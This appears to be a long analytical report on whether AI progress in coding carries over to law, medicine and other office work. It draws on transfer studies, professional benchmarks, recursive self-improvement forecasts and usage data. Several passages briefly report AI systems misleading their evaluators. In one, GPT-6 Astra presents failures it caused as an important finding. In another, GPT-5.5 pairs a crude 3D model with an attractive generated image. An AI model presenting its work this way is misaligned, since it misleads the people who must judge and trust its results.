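Whether skills transfer between fields is a separate question from which field comes next. If training on code improved a model's legal reasoning, models would get better at legal work even if nobody could check that work. Researchers first looked for this effect in pretraining.

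In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of code and English. Each model had 374 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In one series, the total amount of text was fixed, so code replaced some of the English. In the other, every model was trained on the same amount of English, and some were also trained on code. The researchers trained five models on each mixture to account for random variation between training runs.

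More code in training helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into logical notation. On the harder logic test, the trend line implied a gain of about 15 percentage points between no code and all code. More code hurt performance on turning active sentences into passive ones, recognising what a speaker implies, and general knowledge. Across a large collection of other tasks, it spread the results out and raised the best quarter, but the average effect was not statistically significant in the main comparison.

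Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and reported more positive results. Their best training recipe started with half code and half text, then switched to mostly text. It beat training on text alone by 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and by about 4% on world knowledge. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

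The order and proportions of code and text in training mattered. A model trained first on code alone reasoned slightly better still, but it scored about 14% lower than the text-only model on world knowledge (1.041 / 1.21 ≈ 0.86). That agrees with Petty's finding about facts, and it matters for professions such as law and medicine, which require knowing a great many facts. Both teams used models far smaller than today's, so the sizes of their effects are mainly of historical interest. Developers were already acting on the general idea. Code made up 17% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3, up from 4.5% for Llama 2.

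### Training in one subject and testing in another

Later experiments studied the training that comes after pretraining. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in two ways. One version learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers. The other learned by imitation, copying correct solutions that a larger model had written. The percentages show why the method matters:

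| Test | Before | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The two versions improved almost equally at mathematics. Training by imitation made the model much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics did not weaken this ability, and it raised the model's programming score by 11 points and its score on the medical questions by less than three.

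Part of the improvement may come from abilities the model already had. Planning scores rose by more than 50 points under both methods, and mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning. A model that has only been pretrained often has abilities its scores don't reflect, and almost any further training may help it work through a question and give a usable answer.

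*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks that included law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. In the most extreme case, a coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere.

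Those 18 models differed in many ways, so the team also trained three versions of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One version was trained on mathematics, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on the other subjects did improve performance in mathematics and code.

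Hu's results are less encouraging than Huan's, perhaps because training had less hidden ability to bring out. Hu's team generally chose models that could already follow instructions and answer clearly. The models that companies sell to law firms can already do both well, so if this explanation is right, Hu's results are the better guide to what one more round of coding practice would do for legal work. However, the three models in the controlled part of the study had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might transfer more of what it learns from coding to other work.

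Experiments from 2026 suggest that transfer depends on the subject being tested. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its mathematics score rose by 18 to 26 points whichever subject it was trained on. Its score on logic problems about truth-tellers and liars rose by 77 points after training on such problems, but by only 4 to 13 points after training on anything else. The team attributes this to pretraining, which included plenty of mathematics but few truth-teller problems. By that reasoning, training on other subjects should improve a model's work on published law more than its work on a firm's private way of running a merger.

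Training on one subject can also undo earlier gains in another. When Yang's team trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score was 13 points lower than after training on science alone. Mixing the subjects reduced this loss.

Code appears to be a weaker source of transfer than mathematics. In *ROSS* (2026), a model received an extra round of training on a selection of its own answers. Training on mathematics improved all the measured scores for programming and following instructions. Training on code left mathematics scores roughly unchanged, with one competition score down by 1.8 points and two others up by 1.6 and 2.7. These competitions are short, so each change amounts to less than one problem. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* reports the same imbalance. These experiments offer little support for expecting coding practice to make AI a better lawyer,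 because training on code had only small effects even on mathematics, the field closest to it.

Companies, however, train commercial models on many subjects together. With Yang's mixed training, a single model scored 80% on mathematics, 40% on science and 95% on logic, close to or better than the scores from training on each subject separately. A company can therefore probably add legal training without losing much coding ability, as long as it has a way to grade legal work.

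### Marking work that has no automatic test

One substitute for a test is a reward model, a second AI system that learns to score answers. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a training system that runs programs against test cases, matches many mathematical answers exactly, and uses reward models for answers that people can word in many ways. For searches, its reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. If it gives the two answers scores *a* and *b*, its estimated chance that the first is better is

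1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

A lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. Developers can then use the score as the reward for an open-ended answer.

Yin's team compared this approach with automatic checking. They trained copies of the same four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using either mathematics problems with checked answers or ordinary conversation with a reward model that never saw a correct answer. These are the results in per cent:

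| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved programming as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics with checked answers led to only about half the conversation score that training on conversation did. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checked questions from a range of subjects, scored no better in conversation, at 30.3%.

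This weakens a strict reading of Wei's law, since a model can evidently learn a lot without any objective check. But another AI system judged the conversations, so the result shows that one model learned to write what two others rated highly. High ratings don't guarantee accuracy, since an answer about a lease can please every reader and still misstate the law.

Written marking guides are a more specific alternative. An expert lists what a good answer must contain and how much each point is worth, and an AI grader decides which points an answer meets. For a confidentiality agreement, a lawyer might give three marks for stating how long the duty lasts, two for allowing disclosure to a court and one for saying what happens to documents at the end. A draft that meets the first and last points earns 4 out of 6, a reward of 0.67. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported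 that training on such guides improved medical answers more than giving each answer a single overall mark. Their medical test also used marking guides, so it did not measure whether patients would be better off.

Guides make much more professional work trainable, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink count them as a form of checking in their index. But guides are limited by what their writers can recognize. A lawyer's guide can't include a weakness that nobody will notice for five years. Tests with objective answers don't have this limit, so a model that trains on them can become better than the best people in the field, as has happened in mathematics. In work that only experts can mark, matching the experts is a more plausible result, at least until someone finds a better measure, and it would still be enough to change a profession.

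### A general factor across tests

Models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in language models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. They interpreted the main dimension as general ability and the third as programming. On this evidence, a model that is excellent at code is likely to be better than most other models at legal questions too.

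It does not follow that the code made it better at law. Companies with more money train larger models on more of everything. Suppose that each model's score in a subject is the sum of its developer's resources and a separate amount that depends on training in that subject alone. If resources vary four times as much as the separate amounts, the correlation between code and law across models is

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8,

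although no training in one subject has any effect on the other. A company that doubled its coding practice would raise its coding score and leave law where it was.

The training experiments show that a model's score in one area can be a poor guide to its score in another. Huan's imitation model gained 39 points on competition mathematics but lost 27 on following instructions. Yin's two models scored level in programming, yet one scored twice as high as the other in conversation.

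The correlation still helps with forecasting if companies keep developing models as they have so far. Next year's models will probably be better at both code and law, whatever the reason. The correlation becomes a poor guide when a company concentrates on one field, as Shumer says happened with coding.

### Writing code to do other work

Coding ability can help another profession without any transfer, because a program may be the best way to do part of the job. Suppose an accountant wants to find duplicate payments among 200,000 invoices. A model that reads them one by one will be slow and will make mistakes. A coding agent can write a short program, run it, fix it when it crashes and list the duplicates. Some non-programmers already use coding agents this way.

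Code in pretraining may also help models operate other software. To look something up in a calendar or a database, an agent has to write a request with brackets, colons and quotation marks in exactly the right order. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), which studied small models, points out that such sequences are very common in code and rare in prose, so a model trained mostly on prose assigns them a low probability at every step. Code also provides billions of examples in which every bracket is closed. *How Code Empowers LLMs*, a summary of a survey of research, treats training on code as a prerequisite for agents that use tools.

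This route applies widely, since most office work already passes through software. Access to software was one of the two features on which tasks scored highest in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index. But it provides no check that the program answers the right question. The accountant's program may run without errors and still list two instalments of the same bill as a duplicate. As with expert systems, the gain is also limited by how much of the job a program can do.

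### AI that speeds up AI research

Patel argues in a November 2026 essay that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers, and that so much progress will follow within a year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, how easily a field's work can be checked would matter little, because better general systems would match experts in law, medicine and management at about the same time.

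His argument starts from the mathematics results. He thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because companies care mainly about whether a new method works, and they can check that with a training run. For instance, they can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A system that tries thousands of ideas and keeps those that improve the score would be doing useful research even if it never had a deep new idea.

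Patel also has evidence that research is already speeding up. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. METR's finding is the most useful because it comes from outside the company and concerns results. The OpenAI figure measures spending, which can grow much faster than results do.

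Critics have questioned whether AI research is so easy to check. Cindy Wu wrote that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good general measures exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, and that advances in AI tend to spread. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on translation but proved just as useful for generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and people now use them for many other tasks.

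These are good examples of methods spreading, but they are weaker evidence about professional skill, because a general method still needs something to learn from. Patel cites a study he paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered text and generated more of it, which they can do without knowing any other field. Neither technique will recover what a surgeon or a negotiator has never written down. Patel's argument depends on future systems learning such things on the job, as people do, and he says current models can't do this. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't edit his videos even though it can solve a prize problem.

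Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI may speed up its own development but doubts that the effect will sustain itself for long. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10–20% chance that better software alone will cause explosive progress within three years, with computing power and real-world data roughly fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%.

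They disagree about how large a further improvement each improvement in AI leads to, as a multiple *g* of the one before. If *g* is below 1, the total is 1 / (1 − *g*) times the original improvement, or twice as much when *g* is 0.5 and ten times as much when it is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, progress continues until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips or experiments that take a fixed time. When *g* is close to 1, a small difference in it can therefore change the forecast greatly, and a doubling of speed at one company is not enough to determine *g*.

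Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

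## Tests of AI on coding and on other professional work

In Shumer's account, AI's gains in coding reach other fields later, sometimes after about a year. To check this, researchers need a measure of ability that works for both coding and other professions. Most benchmarks report a percentage, but percentages from different benchmarks are rarely comparable.

### Why equal scores can mean different abilities

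At the end of 2025 the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, was 72.6%. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model had also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The equal scores don't mean that AI made no progress in those nine months, because the two versions contain different tasks. GPT-6 Astra spent about 40 minutes on each task in OSWorld 2.0.

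Comparing scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, can be misleading. Codex running GPT-5.5 scored 82% on an earlier version, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on version 4.0.

Comparing scores across fields is even harder, because a score depends on which tasks the testers chose. If a law test consists of five-minute corrections to contracts and a programming test consists of programs that take a week to write, a model could score 50% on both and be far better at programming than at law.

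### Measuring tasks by their length

METR's measure of task length, which Shumer cited, reduces this problem. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in a skilled person's working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* measures how strongly a task's length affects the model's chance of success. On METR's software tasks *β* averaged roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. By this formula, a model with a one-hour horizon would score about 90% on five-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks. If one model scored 50% on five-minute tasks and another scored 50% on eight-hour tasks, the second model's horizon would be 96 times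 as long as the first's.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to existing benchmarks and, with a different method, to Tesla's self-driving software. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed that *β* was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

In early 2025 the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on software, science questions and contest mathematics, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

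These figures are rough. Many benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so METR had to estimate it. One researcher, for example, timed himself on school mathematics problems. METR also pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly left out.

Even the software figures are less exact than they look. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, noted that the best models passed through the one-to-four-hour range in 2025, and that METR's set had only 14 tasks of that length.

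### GDPval and the judgement of experts

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and attached the files needed. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

When GDPval launched, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts soon afterwards, although AI's economic effects remained muted, and takes this as a sign that GDPval does not fully reflect real jobs. Employers can take years to adopt a capable system, which weakens this argument. A better reason for caution is that GDPval's tasks come with a clear brief and the right files, while professionals often have to work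 out what a client wants and find the documents themselves.

Experts also disagree about what good work is. OpenAI found that two human graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with about half the time by chance. Its automatic grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, and OpenAI warned that it was "not a full substitute" for experts.

GDPval is less useful for judging the newest models. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

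### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept it as at least equally good.

| Results published | Best system | Share of projects done as well as the freelancer |
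|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The record rose from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in just over a year. Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5, so most leading models were well below the record in November.

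Changes to the test, as well as better models, raised the scores. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety let agents operate more than 30 professional programs through the screen, gave them up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised each draft. It set the budget at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. These changes made the test more useful to employers, who want to know what AI can do with good tools, but they also make the early and late scores harder to compare.

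The evaluators also found that longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A client would therefore learn little from a time horizon about which freelance jobs to give an AI system, even though the measure works fairly well for software.

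### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam to cover office work more widely. More than 250 professionals contributed to its tasks, which number about 1,500 and span 55 fields. Many of the tasks are based on projects that had taken days or weeks. Where possible, a program checks the agent's result against a professional's. If an agent plans the path of a cutting tool, for example, the program first checks for collisions and gives a score of zero if it finds one, however accurate the rest of the path is.

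The researchers sorted the public tasks into three groups, and the two leading models in the October 2026 version of their paper had these results in per cent:

| Group | Codex with GPT-5.5: fully correct | Codex: partial credit | Claude Code with Fable 5: fully correct | Claude Code: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach soon (67 tasks) | 38.1 | 64.7 | 34.3 | 63.4 |
| One or more from each field (55 tasks) | 22.7 | 36.0 | 20.9 | 34.1 |
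| Hardest (38 tasks) | 0 | 11.2 | 0 | 5.2 |

Overall, Codex got 24.0% of the tasks fully right and Claude Code 22.0%, a difference of about three tasks. In the hardest group, the main agents averaged below 1%.

The same agent got different results on an earlier version. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 26.2% of the assignments and 8.6% of the hardest ones. The model had not got worse by October, so the later version must have changed the tasks, the groups or the scoring.

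In OpenAI's September announcement, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, about 11 points higher than Fable 5's 48.7%. OpenAI seems to have used a different measure from the paper, which reports that Fable 5 got 22.0% fully right. Averaging the paper's partial-credit scores over all three groups gives Fable 5 about 40%, which is closer to OpenAI's figure but still doesn't match it. It therefore isn't safe to conclude that GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the paper's best result.

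### The newest models

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model received about the same context as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this still meant failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. A fairly high average score can go with very few usable results. If a model met each of a task's ten requirements independently with probability 0.65, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). In practice mistakes tend to occur together, so the chance would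 be higher, but an employer would still have to check everything.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Both could be right if Epoch's standard is higher than the industry's or if OpenAI chose easier work. Epoch's result is better evidence about whether a firm could let these models work unsupervised, because the judges were people who needed the work done. But it covers only one research organisation, and most offices do very different work.

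In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The researchers designed the benchmark to be very hard, so these low scores don't show that the models are poor at ordinary legal or financial work.

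GPT-6.2 Astra led overall even though Kan and colleagues rated it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor had a similar profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* placed that model above Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but below it in software. The best coding model at a given time is therefore not always the best choice for other demanding work.

### Is other work a year behind coding?

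The delay between two fields is the time since coding was at the level the other field has reached now. If coding's time horizon is *R* times as long and has been doubling every *d* months, the delay in months is

*d* × log₂ *R*.

In METR's 2025 comparison, AI's time horizons were about 50 times shorter for computer use than for software, where they were doubling about every four months. At that rate, a 50-fold gap is a lag of 4 × log₂ 50 ≈ 23 months, close to METR's own estimate of about two years. At the average doubling time since 2019, seven months, the lag would be more than three years.

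The delay between two fields stays constant only if AI improves at the same rate in both. Self-driving improved by about 0.6 doublings a year and software by three, so self-driving fell roughly ten months further behind each year. If AI improved that slowly at legal work, lawyers would see what programmers have seen later than today's delay suggests.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) provides a more relevant estimate. It tests agents on 480 tasks in investment banking, law and consulting. Specialists created imitation workplaces with an average of 166 files each, and estimated that the tasks would take a professional 1.8 hours on average, or 2.4 hours in law. The best agent at launch in January 2026, running Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24% of the tasks at the first attempt.

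If METR's formula holds for these tasks with the same *β*, a score of 24% on 1.8-hour tasks implies a horizon of about 29 minutes. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 on software, published the same month, was ten times as long. That puts these tasks 13 months behind software if software horizons double every four months, or 23 months behind if they double every seven. Because METR's figure has wide error bars, the 13-month estimate could be anywhere between 8 and 22 months.

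This estimate may be too high. The specialists could see frontier agents' attempts while writing the tasks, and could revise tasks that were too easy for the agents. Agents also had to meet several requirements at once. If a model met each requirement 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 24% of tasks with four requirements.

When researchers introduced the software-repair test SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. A year later, Anthropic reported 49% on a cleaned-up version. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% over almost the same period two years later. This suggests that AI's progress on other professional work trails its progress on coding by two years, but the evidence is weak because passing a program's tests is a different kind of success from satisfying a client with a video.

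GDPval suggests that AI's abilities in other professions do not lag behind its abilities in coding. If a model matches experts on tasks that take them hours or days, the tasks it can complete in those occupations seem to be at least as long as those it can complete in software.

| Comparison | Implied delay behind coding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, around the end of 2025 | None | Clear briefs and all the files supplied |
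| *APEX-Agents*, January 2026 | 13–23 months | Writers could make tasks harder for current agents |
| Computer use, early 2025 | About two years | Few benchmarks, and old data |
| Freelance projects and SWE-bench | About two years | Different standards of success |
| Self-driving, early 2025 | Growing by about ten months a year | Not office work |

A delay of one to two years is therefore plausible for office work that has a clear brief and a result that specialists can mark. The popular figure of one year is at the optimistic end of that range. If the delay held steady, a lawyer could have Shumer's experience of February 2026 between early 2027 and early 2028, at least on tasks of this kind. None of these comparisons measures the delay for running a department, calming an angry client or nursing a patient.

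### Tasks that are easy to set and mark

Benchmarks may make AI look better than it is because their makers choose tasks that are self-contained and easy to mark. METR therefore expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in the same field. It also suspects that researchers choose to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI seem to improve faster than it does across the economy.

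AI benchmarks cover fields of work unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched benchmark tasks to a US government database of occupations and found too few from management and law relative to those fields' economic importance. Sun and colleagues found that 16 well-known benchmarks together missed 13 of the 55 fields they considered. By their count, SWE-bench covers 5 fields and GDPval covers 16.

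Agents' Last Exam covers a wide range of work, but it also needed tasks whose results a program could check. A request to reproduce an existing game would qualify, because a program can compare the copy's map with the original's, but a request to design a role-playing game with monsters would be rejected because there is no correct answer to compare it with. For many designers, deciding what the game should be is the harder and better-paid part of the job.

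A benchmark can also leave out what an experienced employee knows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon refers roughly to work a new employee or outside contractor could do in eight hours. Someone with years at the firm might do the same work much faster.

The available evidence mostly supports this objection. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but got only 23.3% of tasks fully right on the part of Agents' Last Exam that runs on similar computers and is open to command-line agents. Those tasks are longer and come from professionals' own projects. At Epoch, models did best on clearly defined coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that required judgement. But some tasks are hard to do even though they are easy to mark, including the hardest group in Agents' Last Exam, which almost every agent failed.

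Automatic marking can also inflate a score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. When it judged newer ones, it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom alongside an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model to see that it is crude, and AI judges are often poor at operating the software this requires. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them.

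### Old models, poor tools and strict marking

Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is, because papers take months to write and the models tested may be out of date by the time people quote the results. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model available in November scored 2.6 times as high as July's best.

A model's score also depends on the program used to run it. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 got 7.2% of tasks fully right in Codex but 20.5% in OpenClaw, another program for running agents. Someone who saw only the Codex result would have badly underrated the model. The gap is unusually large, however, and Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model generally mattered about three times as much as the choice of program.

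The same thing happened on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard setup and 99.9% with a different one. METR made a related point about OSWorld, a benchmark whose creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A better tool may quickly fix such failures, in which the system picks the right button but misses it.

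All-or-nothing marking can hide useful work, so it is a misleading test of whether AI can help professionals, though it is the right way to judge whether AI can work alone. Kan and colleagues normally give no credit in law and finance for an answer that is only partly right. Under such a rule, a draft with one wrong clause scores zero, although a lawyer might save an hour by correcting it. Models also lose marks when their safety filters refuse a task.

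Benchmark makers sometimes remove tasks that AI has learned to do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Keeping the task and giving the best models full marks on it would have raised their average only slightly, from 65% to about 68%. But if a benchmark keeps dropping solved tasks for several years, its scores could stay flat while AI takes over more and more of the job.

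Sun and colleagues stopped each run after five hours, though the projects had taken people weeks. A longer limit would probably have changed little, because agents reached the five-hour limit in only 3.8% of runs, and most failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

Because of poor tools and old models, AI's current ability is often higher than published scores suggest, so a forecaster should expect sudden jumps. But because the test tasks are self-contained, AI may score very high on them and still not do a large part of the job.

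### Differences within a profession

A field's average score depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 earned partial-credit scores of about 50–55% in business and law, lower than in computational mathematics but much higher than in education, where they scored less than 25%. Those results would place law among the easier fields for AI, but the legal and financial tasks Kan and colleagues used were so difficult for the models that the researchers switched to partial credit to tell them apart.

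AI's performance can vary as much between tasks within one job as between professions. Epoch's researchers found that AI could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A junior researcher could make the same setup mistake, but a supervisor would hope they noticed it before drawing conclusions.

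Scores on office administration tasks also vary between business functions. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks agents on how well they carry out requests inside small simulated companies, judging only whether the resulting records are correct. GPT-6.2 Astra led on human resources tasks with 43%, while in another business function even the second-placed model reached 60%. Zapier sells automation software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but that gives it little reason to favour one function over another.

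Progress is uneven even within coding. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's score for moving databases from one system to another rose from 42.7% to 63.9%, but the score on DeepSWE, another software benchmark, rose by only 1.4 points. Outside coding, AutomationBench scores rose from 18.1% to 41.4% between the same two models, while scores on a benchmark of professional health questions rose from 60.5% to 63.4%. Other work can therefore appear to be catching up with coding or falling behind it, depending on which tests are compared.

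Progress can also be abrupt in tasks that have little to do with coding. OpenAI tested how accurately its models could read printed scores of string quartets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra 0.84.

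## Records of use, output and employment

Lawyers, recruiters and salespeople have started using coding agents, and their numbers are growing faster than programmers'. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported in June that office workers made up about a fifth of Codex's users and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Among companies that buy OpenAI's products, the number of weekly Codex users has grown 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering since February, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*.

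A growth rate does not show how many users were added unless the starting number is known. If 2 lawyers and 2,000 engineers had been using Codex in February, growth at these rates would have added 214 lawyers and 8,000 engineers.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures the use of Codex from OpenAI's own records. In the four weeks to 11 June, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those at outside organisations and nearly all of OpenAI's staff. The researchers measured how heavily people used it by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates. At outside organisations, Codex generated 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens and 1.9% of the average legal user's, with ChatGPT generating the rest. But it generated 17.6% of the tokens for all legal users combined, so a few of them must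 use it heavily while most barely use it.

At OpenAI, the median legal employee generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's companion post gives a 27-fold rise for engineers and a 56-fold rise for researchers. None of these figures measures finished work. Part of the increase came from staff switching from a chatbot to an agent, which may write a plan, a program and several checks before producing the same one-page summary that a chatbot would have written directly.

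OpenAI's records also show that its legal and recruiting staff took up Codex at least three months after its engineers. By January 2026 the engineers were already generating more than half of their tokens in Codex, while legal and recruiting staff barely used it. The share in those departments reached about 20% in early April and 75% within another month, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions. The lag in use may be much shorter than the lag in AI's ability, which benchmarks suggest is one to two years, but people can take up a tool before it does their work well. OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use of Codex, and Johnston and colleagues warn that the company is not typical.

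The Next Web pointed out that every statistic in the study came from OpenAI, which profits if people use Codex. The 1.9% figure is more convincing than the 108-fold growth because a company selling agents to lawyers would have preferred a larger number.

### A lawyer with a coding agent

In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic studied whether people in other occupations succeed when they use its coding agent, Claude Code. The study covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier was able to infer the user's occupation from the transcript in about 70% of sessions. Other classifiers judged whether the user got what they wanted and looked for firm evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it.

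Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by software workers were verified successes, compared with 29% for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups all had rates within seven percentage points of the software workers' rate, and managers had a slightly higher rate than software workers. When partial successes are included, the rates were 89% for software workers and 88% for everyone else.

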